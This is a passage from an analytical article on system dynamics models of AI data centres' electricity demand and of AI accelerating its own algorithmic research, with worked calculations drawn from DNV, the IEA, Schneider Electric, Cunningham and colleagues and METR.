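| A quarter more power | 18.75/20 = 0.94 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Each data centre needs half the power | 15/10 = 1.50 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Firms want 40 data centres | 15/40 = 0.375 | 16/40 = 0.40 | 0.375 | 15 |

The extra chips do not allow any more data centres to be built, because power is scarcer. A quarter more power allows only one more data centre before chips become the limit. The elasticity of building is one with respect to the scarcer input and zero with respect to the other, and which input is scarcer can change within a year.

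In the last row, firms double their plans and still open 15 data centres. The number built is the number wanted multiplied by the ratio of available power to required power, and required power doubles along with the number wanted, so the two increases cancel out. While a limit binds, demand affects the queue but not construction. The research firm Rhodium Group points out that forecasts based on requests for grid connections overestimate demand, compared with forecasts based on hardware shipments. A modeller who used those requests as required power would therefore overstate the shortage.

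The formula as printed also does not cap the share at 1. With power for 30 data centres and chips for 24, the share comes to 1.2 and firms build more than they want. Anyone rebuilding the model can fix this by adding 1 as a third entry in the brackets.

### Chip generations and the learning curve

The model sorts chips into four generations by process node, a nominal measure of transistor size in nanometres: legacy (28 and above), mainstream (14 to 22), advanced (5 to 10) and leading edge (3 and below). Within each generation, transistors shrink first through research, as a function of time, and then through experience once factories produce the chips in volume.

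Two formulas turn node size S into performance and power, both for a die, the piece of silicon that makes up one chip:

operations per second per die = β × (S_ref / S)ⁿ

power per die = P₀ × (S₀ / S)^α

The terms β, P₀, S_ref and S₀ are reference values, and n lies between 1.7 and 2.0. If n is 2 and α is 1, halving the node size gives four times the operations for twice the power, so operations per watt double. With a positive α, Özgün and colleagues' formula makes the power of each die rise as transistors shrink, and their results also show it rising, although they write in one place that power consumption falls. Power per operation falls only if n is larger than α.

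The price of a die follows a learning curve, which is an equation for how cost falls as producers gain experience:

cost = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−λ)

Q is the cumulative output since production began, Q₀ is its value at the starting point, and C₀ is the cost there. The paper doesn't give its value of λ, so this example uses 0.32. Each doubling of cumulative output then multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or about 0.80, so a die that cost $100 costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three.

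Cumulative output keeps doubling quickly only while annual output grows. A factory that has made one million dies and keeps making a million a year reaches its first doubling after one year, the second after three and the third after seven. If cumulative output grows by 25 per cent a year, cost falls by about 7 per cent a year. A power shortage that holds back chip orders therefore also slows the fall in chip prices. According to the paper, physical limits reduce the gains in cost and efficiency below 5 nanometres.

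### The cost of a computation

The model adds up the costs of chips, buildings, racks and power supply, and sets other running costs as a fixed ratio of that total. It then adds the cost of electricity, divides the sum by the number of computations performed to get a cost per computation, and adds a profit margin to get the price customers pay.

A piece of AI hardware might draw one kilowatt and cost $40,000, including its share of the building and its contents. Over a five-year life, that is $8,000 a year. Running it all year, with 25 per cent extra for cooling and other overheads, uses 10,950 kilowatt-hours, which cost $876 at 8 cents each. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, every 10¹⁸ operations cost 28 cents, excluding staff and maintenance. That would rise to 31 cents if the price of electricity doubled, or fall to 14 cents if instead the chips performed twice as many operations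 a second at the same price and power.

Electricity is only a tenth of the cost in this example, but hardware left idle for a year waiting for a connection wastes $8,000, about nine times its annual electricity bill. This may be why developers will pay a lot to get power sooner. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of off-grid supply for American data centres, concludes that getting power quickly matters more than the price of energy.

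### Why efficiency has to be endogenous

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" in Forbes. They multiplied at least 100 million internet devices by the electricity they thought each one needed. The result, as quoted in American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo*, was 290 billion kilowatt-hours, or about 8 per cent of US demand. Adding chip factories and unconnected computers brought the total to 13 per cent, and they thought it reasonable to project that this would reach half of the grid's electricity within a decade.

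The starting figure, Mills's estimate of internet-related electricity use, was wrong. *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), a memo from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, replaced his assumptions with measured data where possible and cut the estimate by a factor of about eight. In a later rebuttal, the laboratory complained that the press was still citing the original numbers. According to the introduction to *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, Mills prepared the work for the Greening Earth Society, which was funded by a coal-centred association.

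By 2010, data centres used about 2 per cent of US electricity, according to a slide from NASEO, the association of American state energy officials. The forecast rise from 8 to 50 per cent in ten years implies growth of 20 per cent a year. Starting from 1 per cent, an eighth of the original claim, the same growth leads to about 6 per cent. The comparison is loose because the 2 per cent leaves out home and office computers, but it suggests that most of the error lay in the starting figure and that correcting it would still have left the forecast too high.

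According to Özgün and colleagues, data centres' electricity use worldwide doubled between 2000 and 2005, rose by 56 per cent in the next five years and then hardly rose for several more. Growth slowed because operators learned to run several virtual servers on one machine, improved their cooling, and moved work from small company server rooms to large facilities run by cloud providers, who had a strong incentive to save power. If computing work grows by 40 per cent a year, energy use grows 29-fold in a decade at fixed efficiency but only doubles if efficiency improves by 30 per cent a year.

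Operators made these changes partly because of their bills, so making efficiency endogenous lets it respond to electricity prices and chip supply. If a modeller entered that 30 per cent as a fixed trend, it would continue at the same pace even if electricity became free or a chip shortage stopped anyone from replacing old machines.

A limit on power doesn't guarantee modest growth in the work AI does. The International Energy Agency's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent in 2025. Ignoring the electricity that goes to training, these figures imply roughly 15 times as much work as the year before, measured in tasks of constant difficulty. Some newer uses, such as video generation and agents, take hundreds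 or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

So the failure of the old forecasts is a better reason to distrust any single figure than to dismiss the new forecasts. IEA 4E's *Data Centre Energy Use*, a review by Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), found published projections of data centre energy use in 2030 ranging from just over 200 to nearly 8,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours). Even estimates for 2020 differed sixfold, from under 200 to 1,200 TWh.

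### Nine feedback loops

In the DNV model, efficiency belongs to one of nine loops, five reinforcing and four balancing.

| Loop | Type | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Grid expansion | Reinforcing | Data centres use more power, which prompts investment in the grid and, after a delay, lets more of them connect |
| Pressure build-up | Reinforcing | Larger plans lower the share that can go ahead, capacity falls behind demand, and plans grow again |
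| Chip production | Reinforcing | Demand for chips expands factories, experience makes chips cheaper, and cheaper computing leads to more data centres |
| Moore's Law | Reinforcing | Smaller transistors do more per watt, margins and service improve, firms build more, and chip makers shrink transistors further |
| Quality degradation | Reinforcing | Oversupply squeezes margins, service gets worse, customers will pay less, and the oversupply grows |
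| Capacity adjustment | Balancing | New data centres meet demand, so firms plan fewer |
| Efficiency gains | Balancing | When electricity takes a larger part of the price, operators buy more efficient chips, which brings that part down |
| Economies of scale | Balancing | When equipment and buildings take a larger part of the price, operators build bigger data centres, which cost less per operation |
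| Price moderation | Balancing | Low prices attract customers, the added demand eases competition, and prices recover |

Some of these loops work only part of the time. Grid expansion matters only when power is the scarcer input. Capacity adjustment stops working when either limit binds, because firms then build the same amount whether they plan more or less. The pressure build-up loop is weaker than it looks for the same reason. Larger plans lower the share of planned data centres that firms build, but not the number, as in the example where firms wanted 40. The queue grows because demand rises while construction stays the same.

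The written description also uses "demand supply gap" in two opposite senses. In the capacity adjustment loop, the gap is unmet demand, and closing it leads firms to plan less capacity. In the quality degradation loop, a shrinking market widens the gap, which makes sense only if the gap is surplus capacity. One variable can't have both meanings in the same equation unless it changes sign, so a reader rebuilding the model would have to guess how the gap is defined.

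None of the nine loops runs from data centres' demand to the price of electricity, which comes from DNV's larger model of the energy system. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, model that connection from the side of an investor who builds power stations to maximise revenue. Demand from data centres pushes prices up, which should attract new supply. But the investor doesn't know whether the forecast load will appear, projects can fail, and each new power station lowers the price that all the others earn. Investment may therefore be too slow to keep prices stable. In DNV's grid expansion loop, by contrast, pressure on the grid leads to investment after a delay, without an investor who might hold back. (Who pays for the data centres themselves was the subject of the previous section.)

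### The base run and its tests

In the paper's base run, which simulates North America with standard settings, total energy demand from data centres more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060. Demand would grow faster if chips stopped improving. A quadrupling over 35 years is growth of about 4 per cent a year, whereas the IEA expects global consumption to grow by 14 per cent a year between 2025 and 2030, from 485 TWh to 950 TWh. The two figures cover different regions, but if North American demand also doubled by 2030, a quadrupling by 2060 would leave only one more doubling for the next thirty years.

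DNV has since published a much higher forecast. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that DNV expects data centres to use 6,400 TWh worldwide in 2060, about 13 times the IEA's figure for 2025.

In the run, the mix of chip generations changes faster than energy use. For AI data centres, advanced chips peak in the late 2020s, and by the 2030s almost all new installations use leading-edge chips. However, mainstream chips make up nearly 80 per cent of new installations at present in the run, which seems to conflict with the paper's own definitions, where AI accelerators belong to the advanced generation. If that share is wrong, the run would understate the efficiency of today's AI hardware and overstate how much it can still improve.

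The paper's abstract has AI overtaking general computing in the 2030s, but its results have AI's power capacity passing that of general computing in the 2040s, as demand accelerates. The abstract may refer to work done rather than power, but the later date looks too late on current figures. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. If these centres used more than about a third of the 485 TWh that all data centres used in 2025, they will use more than half of the 950 TWh expected in 2030. If they used a quarter, and AI-focused and other data centres kept growing at the same rates after 2030, AI-focused centres would overtake the rest around 2034, or around 2037 if they used a fifth. According to the World Economic Forum, DNV's newer forecast also has AI dominating from 2035.

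The grid is never a constraint in the base run, because it can expand by up to 15 GW a year. The abstract's warning that the grid could become a bottleneck therefore comes from separate tests, in which Özgün and colleagues cut grid availability to 50 and then 25 per cent. In these tests, the grid starts to constrain AI in the 2030s, and AI's power capacity and energy demand shrink in proportion. The paper is inconsistent about general computing, because one sentence describes it as competing with AI for scarce power and another describes it as unaffected.

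They also halved and doubled two properties of the chips:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Energy efficiency doubled | Operators replace old hardware quickly, costs fall, and both types of data centre use less energy |
| Energy efficiency halved | Operators keep old hardware for longer, and costs rise; general computing's energy use converges with the base run around the 2050s |
| Operations per die doubled | Much more computing, with little extra energy use |
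| Operations per die halved | Energy use falls drastically for both types |

In this model, worse chips restrain electricity use by making the industry smaller, even though they need more electricity for the same work. Halving what a chip does doubles the hardware cost of each operation, from 28 cents to 56 in the cost example. Customers then buy less, factories gain less experience, and the reinforcing loops that drive growth weaken.

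The efficiency tests are harder to accept. In them, AI's energy use falls in proportion as efficiency rises, so doubling efficiency would cut energy use by about half, even though costs also fall. Lower costs ought to attract more customers, whose use would offset part of the saving. This effect depends on how people adopt AI.

### Bottlenecks in 2026

A ceiling of 15 GW a year appears high enough to accommodate the IEA's projection. An increase of 465 TWh in five years is equivalent to adding about 11 GW of constant load each year worldwide, although connections have to be larger than the average load. The IEA also reports slow grid connections, tight equipment supplies and, increasingly, resistance from local communities. Particular places can run short even when the yearly total is sufficient, and the DNV model can't show this because it doesn't divide its supply side into regions.

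A chart in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows bottlenecks on a time scale that runs to six years. It lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins chips into one unit). *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* adds backlogs for high-voltage circuit breakers and the special steel used in transformers.

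The DNV rule covers two of these limits, but a modeller can add others by putting more ratios in the brackets. If firms have power for 15 data centres, processors for 16 and memory for 12, they open 12. A model that includes only processors would leave out the shortage of high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, which the IEA expects to last at least until the end of 2027.

Firms also look for ways around a limit. Many American developers plan to burn natural gas on site, which adds power without waiting for the grid. To supply a data centre reliably, they need 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than it draws, so 10 GW of turbines supports only about 6 to 8 GW of computing. Orders for turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, so developers may now have to wait for turbines instead of a grid connection. The IEA doubts that generating power on site is necessarily faster.

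The IEA concludes that bottlenecks make the fastest growth before 2030 less likely, but that investment in relieving them could push demand above its central projection after that. To capture this, a model would need to represent the limits as stocks, such as factories and power lines that take years to build, instead of as a fixed yearly ceiling.

### Schneider Electric's four scenarios

*Artificial Intelligence and electricity* (Paccou and Wijnhoven, 2024) translates four schools of thought about AI into system dynamics scenarios up to 2035. Rémi Paccou directs sustainability research at Schneider Electric, a manufacturer of electrical equipment, and Fons Wijnhoven is an associate professor at the University of Twente. According to Özgün and colleagues, Paccou and Wijnhoven's model includes public concern, which DNV leaves out.

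A different loop dominates each scenario:

- In Sustainable AI, a reinforcing loop links the two industries. AI helps to run a cleaner and more efficient grid, which supports more AI, and after 2029 efficiency begins to offset new building.
- In Limits to Growth, shortages of grid power and specialised chips form a balancing loop, and growth levels off as in the archetype of the same name.
- In Abundance Without Boundaries, efficiency makes AI cheaper and total use rises by more than efficiency saves.
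- In Energy Crisis, AI outgrows the grid before anyone responds, and its electricity use then collapses.

The Spanish trade site Smartgridsinfo (2025) and Techzine's *Schneider Electric warns of AI’s impact on energy use* give the global figures, which all start from about 100 TWh in 2025. Paccou and Wijnhoven later wrote an American version, Schneider Electric's *Powering Sustainable AI in the United States* (2025), and a European one with Thomas Le Goff. Schneider Electric also published summaries of the American results, *The triangle that explains AI’s energy problem* (2025), and the European results, *Charting A Sustainable Path for AI Needs a Europe-Wide Approach* (2025).

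| Scenario | World, 2030 | World, 2035 | United States, 2030 | Europe, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable AI | 620 TWh | 785 TWh | 261 TWh | 90 TWh |
| Limits to Growth | 510 TWh | 570 TWh | 127 TWh | 45 TWh |
| Abundance Without Boundaries | 880 TWh | 1,370 TWh | 504 TWh | 145 TWh |
| Energy Crisis | Peak of 670 TWh in 2029 | 190 TWh | 186 TWh, after 254 in 2028 | Swings between crisis and recovery |

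The regional versions differ from the global one in more than scale. The United States uses a quarter of the world's AI electricity under Limits to Growth and 57 per cent under Abundance. Bottlenecks also limit growth far more in the later American version, where Limits to Growth reaches about half the level of Sustainable AI, compared with more than four-fifths in the global version. There may be good reasons for the change, but a reader shouldn't combine figures from different versions.

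In all four global scenarios, electricity consumption passes 500 TWh by 2030, at least five times the starting level. The IEA expects AI-focused consumption only to triple, so even the scenario built around shortages grows faster than the IEA's central projection. If consumption kept growing at its 2025 rate of 50 per cent a year, it would increase more than sevenfold by 2030. One year of data isn't enough to tell which projection is closer to the truth, which depends mostly on how soon the bottlenecks ease.

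The most dramatic claim is in Energy Crisis, where electricity use falls from 670 TWh in 2029 to 190 TWh in 2035. If a fifth of the equipment retires each year, as in the earlier examples, and electricity use falls in proportion, stopping all new installation in 2029 would reduce consumption to about 176 TWh by 2035. The scenario therefore requires an almost complete halt to new installation for six years, or operators switching off working machines on a large scale. Electricity shortages alone would be unlikely to cause this, because existing data centres already have their connections. Schneider Electric attributes the fall in the United States to a cascade of infrastructure delays, regional shortages, political backlash and emergency regulation.

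The DNV model could not produce such a collapse from a lack of power. Its rule restricts only new building, so a shortage slows growth, and capacity shrinks no faster than old data centres close. Each team therefore determined whether AI's electricity use could crash when it chose its model's structure, before running any simulations.

*Exploring the AI electricity crisis scenario* (Paccou and Wijnhoven, 2025), a later article on Texas, examines the crisis more closely. It combines three scenarios for AI's demand with three for electricity supply and simulates all nine pairs to see whether and when a crisis occurs. This design suits the purpose better than that of the four-scenario reports, in which demand, policy and grid planning all change together from one scenario to the next, so nobody can tell which of them caused the crisis.

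The sponsor, Schneider Electric, has a commercial interest in the results. It warns that Europe risks an energy crisis without immediate investment in grid infrastructure and smarter electricity management, and it sells equipment for both. Bloomberg's *Looming US Power Crunch to Impair AI Abilities, Schneider Says* (2025) reports that it has also warned of an American shortfall of up to 175 GW by 2033. But according to Utility Dive, the company's American report argues that forecasts of AI taking 9 to 13 per cent of US electricity by 2030 may be too high. The commercial interest is easier to see in the choice of scenarios. The recommended scenario combines steady growth in AI with heavy spending on efficient data centres, storage and the grid, and none of the four has AI growing slowly because customer demand is weak.

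## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Developers can get more capability from their existing chips by researching better algorithms. AI systems now do part of this research, so AI progress can contribute to further progress even if nobody buys more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues model this feedback loop and estimate how close it is to accelerating without any growth in staff or chips.

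### From better algorithms to faster research

The central stock is algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If developers can reach the same level with a third of the compute, A has tripled. The training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

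The flow into this stock is the rate of algorithmic progress, dA/dt. It depends on research staff, on AI capability C, and on A itself. Capability depends on A and on the compute used for training. This gives two loops:

- In the self-loop, past discoveries affect how hard it is to make new ones. They can help, by giving researchers better tools, or hinder, by using up the easy ideas.
- In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster.

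The strength of each link is an elasticity measured with all other inputs fixed, as in the lenders' loop of the investment model. If Y = X^0.4, the elasticity of Y with respect to X is 0.4 at every level of X. Economists have found that the elasticity of the self-loop is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more research.

### Why the strengths add

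The elasticities in this example are illustrative. Suppose A rises by 1 per cent. The self-loop has an elasticity of 0.4, so progress speeds up by 0.4 per cent directly. The elasticity of capability to A is 0.8, so capability rises by 0.8 per cent. The elasticity of progress to capability is 0.5, so this rise speeds up progress by another 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per cent.

Both routes end at dA/dt, so their effects multiply there, and 1.004 × 1.004 is almost exactly 1.008. For small changes, this is nearly the same as adding the strengths of the two routes.

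total strength = self-loop + core loop = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8

Discoveries now arrive 0.8 per cent faster, but the stock they add to is 1 per cent larger. The growth rate of A is the rate of discovery divided by the stock, so it falls by about 0.2 per cent. If the elasticity of progress to capability were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the total would be 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.04, and the growth rate would rise. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs when the total exceeds 1 while staff, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

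The next table shows how long each tenfold improvement in efficiency takes if A starts out tripling every year and the elasticities never change.

| | Total of 0.8 | Total of exactly 1 | Total of 1.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenfold improvement | 2.7 years | 2.1 years | 2.0 years |
| Second | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 1.8 years |
| Third | 6.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |

With a total of 1.04, A would reach infinity after about 23 years. No real quantity can do that, so the elasticities would have to fall at some point. A delay also prevents A from reaching infinity. If each improvement in AI takes a year to reach researchers, last year's capability determines how much AI helps this year. Only the self-loop of 0.4 then operates within each year, and it is too weak to carry A to infinity in any year, though growth can still accelerate. Toby Ord finds that growth towards a vertical asymptote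 is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and considers the time it takes to go round the loop a neglected parameter. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, includes such a delay in its model, as well as a term for research getting harder as capability advances.

A loop below the threshold cannot sustain an acceleration by itself, but it can still speed up progress when outside inputs grow. Suppose staff grow by 10 per cent a year and a 1 per cent rise in staff speeds up progress by 1 per cent. In steady growth, A and dA/dt grow at the same rate, g. With a total strength of 0.8, g = 10% + 0.8g, so g is 50 per cent a year. Without the core loop, g = 10% + 0.4g, so g is 16.7 per cent. The core loop therefore triples the growth rate.

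### The 15 per cent threshold

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine staff, AI researchers and the compute for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts the results of many AI benchmarks on one scale. The condition becomes

return to research × rise in effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

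The return to research already includes the self-loop. Using it means dividing the core loop's strength by 1 minus the self-loop's strength, which gives 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 and 0.64 / 0.6 = 1.07 for the two illustrative cases. The threshold is still 1.

When growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which makes the return 1. They base the efficiency figure on an estimate from 2024. They base the effort figure on growth in laboratories' staff (two- to threefold a year) and in the number of AI chips (about 3.3-fold a year).

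The last term comes from a regression of ECI scores on the logarithm of training compute. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.72) adds about 6.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, gaining one point takes about 15 per cent (1/6.5) more efficiency, which, with a return of 1, takes 15 per cent more research effort. Progress therefore accelerates if each point gained raises research effort by more than 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had raised its research productivity by more than 15 per cent.

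The estimate of what a point has actually been worth begins with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In a survey that Anthropic published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

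4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9 per cent a point. The strength of the loop is then (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 = 0.56. To reach 1, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger. The 9 per cent a point is an average, and the latest points were probably worth more than the first. If productivity had risen 1.5-fold over the first eight points and reached four times its starting level after the next eight, each point in the second half would have added about 13 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had grown 100-fold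 in six months.

### How much the threshold could move

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as the paper acknowledges. It is also self-reported, covers engineering instead of all research, and comes from users of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are counted up to Opus 4.8. In a survey of technical workers by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, respondents reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, those gains would be 2 to 4 per cent per point.

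METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size and framing and because people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. METR's trials with software developers, by contrast, probably underestimate the benefit of AI, because they were missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most (METR, 2026).

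The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 per cent figure. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. Their calculation of growth in research effort leaves out the recent boom in coding agents, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of the research budget goes to running them. The table below shows the threshold recalculated with other values. The tenth of spending and the hundredfold growth are illustrative.

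| Assumption | Return to research | Rise in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and effort both triple each year | 1.0 | 15% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold | 2.1 | 7% |
| Running agents takes a tenth of spending and grows 100-fold | 0.8 | 20% |
| Both changes | 1.6 | 10% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year and nothing else changes, the 9 per cent estimate is already above the threshold. The calibration is therefore better evidence that the loop matters than that it is still too weak. The formula for the return to research also assumes steady growth, which would no longer hold once progress began to accelerate.

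### Evidence from inside the laboratories

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026 to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

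Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

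A doubling can occur without the loop passing the threshold. If the return to research is 1, a loop of strength s multiplies the steady growth of capability by 1/(1 − s). A strength of 0.5 therefore doubles it, and the 0.56 behind the 9 per cent estimate multiplies it by 2.3. The two findings fit together well but are not fully independent, since Tom Cunningham worked on both. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

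Other figures measure how much of the work AI does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects several from company disclosures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts eight hours of an AI agent's running time as one agent-workday. The developers of the AI system Atria Dawn logged their own tasks for *Atria Dawn* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
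|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Pistillo and colleagues |
| Share of code merged at Anthropic that Claude wrote | – | Over 90%, November 2026 | Pistillo and colleagues |
| Agent-workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1, mid-August 2026 | 5.7, November 2026 | OpenAI; Pistillo and colleagues |
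| Share of Atria Dawn development tasks that involved AI | – | 96.5% (713 of 739), 2026 | *Atria Dawn* |

These shares do not directly measure how much faster research goes. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would take 74 per cent as long and go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. At a share of 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast.

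Lines of code are a particularly loose measure of research output. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this need not mean eight times as much research when other work is the bottleneck, though some of his colleagues disagree. For example, a team might test many more ideas but still find good ones about as often as before. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose more direct measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. Cunningham and colleagues' model would benefit most from figures on spending on AI agents, for which they found no data.

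### Bottlenecks

The core loop weakens when AI becomes abundant but another research input stays scarce. At present, that input is often human attention. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning is still a minimal part of the agents' output there.

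Experiments need compute as well as ideas. By one estimate, OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If AI comes up with ten times as many ideas and the laboratory can test only twice as many, the rest have to wait. How far better thinking can replace experiments is unknown, and the one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite on the question was inconclusive. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August, but the company's compute had also grown, so it is unclear whether AI or the extra compute was responsible.

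More agents may not help much once they have found the easy improvements. METR tested this on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first gains more cheaply, but stopped finding more after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking the low apples first. The result comes from one narrow task, and METR (2026) warns that the problems used to test AI on research often don't resemble frontier work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers a related limit, how much research can run in parallel.

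AI can also speed up only part of an algorithm, which produces what the paper calls a growth spurt. If training involves two processes that each cost $1 million and AI can improve only one, making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total from $2 million to $1.1 million. Making it ten times cheaper again saves only another $90,000.

Some algorithms pay off only at large scale. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues suggest

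C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 200 adds nothing until T grows too. Under this formula, the core loop would stall without new chips. Researchers may have found algorithms of this kind because compute was growing, though, and might look for different ones if it stopped.

Data could also be a limit, but the evidence conflicts. One of the paper's sources argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering. Another finds that most of it lets models learn more from the same data. If AI can write good training exercises for its successors, data may become part of the feedback loop rather than a separate limit.

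### Research talent as a stock

The baseline model treats research staff as one number that someone sets from outside. A system dynamics model can divide them into two stocks, novices N and experienced researchers X. This version uses illustrative numbers:

dN/dt = hiring − N − 0.1N

dX/dt = N − 0.1X

Novices take one year on average to become experienced, and a tenth of each group leaves every year. A novice does 30 per cent as much research as an experienced colleague but takes up half of an experienced colleague's time, so each novice reduces the total by 0.2:

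research done = X − 0.2N

A laboratory with 10 novices and 100 experienced researchers, hiring 11 people a year, stays the same size and does 98 units of research. The table, calculated in three-month steps, shows what happens if the laboratory raises hiring to 125 a year.

| Months | Novices | Experienced | Research done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 98 |
| 3 | 39 | 100 | 92 |
| 6 | 59 | 107 | 95 |
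| 9 | 74 | 119 | 104 |
| 12 | 85 | 135 | 118 |

Research falls by 6 per cent in the first three months and is still below its starting level after six. By the end of the year the staff has doubled, but research is up by only 20 per cent. Software engineers call the early dip Brooks's law, after Fred Brooks, who wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Real laboratories have grown even faster than this one, multiplying their staff by two to three each year. If this laboratory kept doubling every year, it would settle at about 79 novices for every 100 experienced researchers, and the average employee would do about half as much research as in the stable laboratory. If it then stopped growing, the same number of people would eventually do 90 per cent more research as the novices gained experience. A forecast based on headcount would miss this gain and could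 predict a slowdown in research too early. The available figures are for all employees, not just researchers, and don't separate people by seniority, so nobody can yet fit this model to a real laboratory.

AI agents may already be reducing the time experienced staff spend training new staff. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments say that attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. If each novice in the model needed a fifth of an experienced colleague's time instead of half, each would add 0.1 to the total, and the dip would disappear.

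A laboratory might also stop hiring novices because agents can do their work. In the model, this raises the amount of research by less than 1 per cent at first, since experienced staff no longer train anyone. After five years, the amount of research is down by about a third because nobody has replaced the people who left. Agents would have to make up the difference, including the judgement of experienced researchers.

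### Narrow and broad capability

An AI that is good at improving algorithms may not be good at other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide capability into a narrow kind, which helps with algorithmic research, and a broad kind, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability is part of the core loop, so algorithmic progress could accelerate while the effects on most of the economy grew slowly.

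Broad capability also accelerates only if it keeps responding to better algorithms. The condition for this has an extra term for how the elasticity of broad capability to A changes as A rises. If every 1 per cent rise in A reduces that elasticity by 0.1 per cent, the stronger illustrative case becomes 1.04 − 0.1 = 0.94, which is below 1. Algorithms then improve at an accelerating rate while the growth of broad capability slows.

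A narrow acceleration is most likely in tasks with clear answers, such as coding and mathematics, because an AI can check its own results. METR's estimate of a doubling mainly covers these tasks, so it is evidence about narrow capability and only weak evidence about whether broad capability is growing faster. Narrow progress could still spill over into broad capability, for example if narrow research led to algorithms that learn from far fewer examples.

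### The loop through the economy

Broad capability also affects AI research indirectly. More capable AI raises output, and part of that output pays for more compute and data, which make AI more capable. Output can mean the whole economy's production or a single company's revenue, though laboratories still get most of their money from investors.

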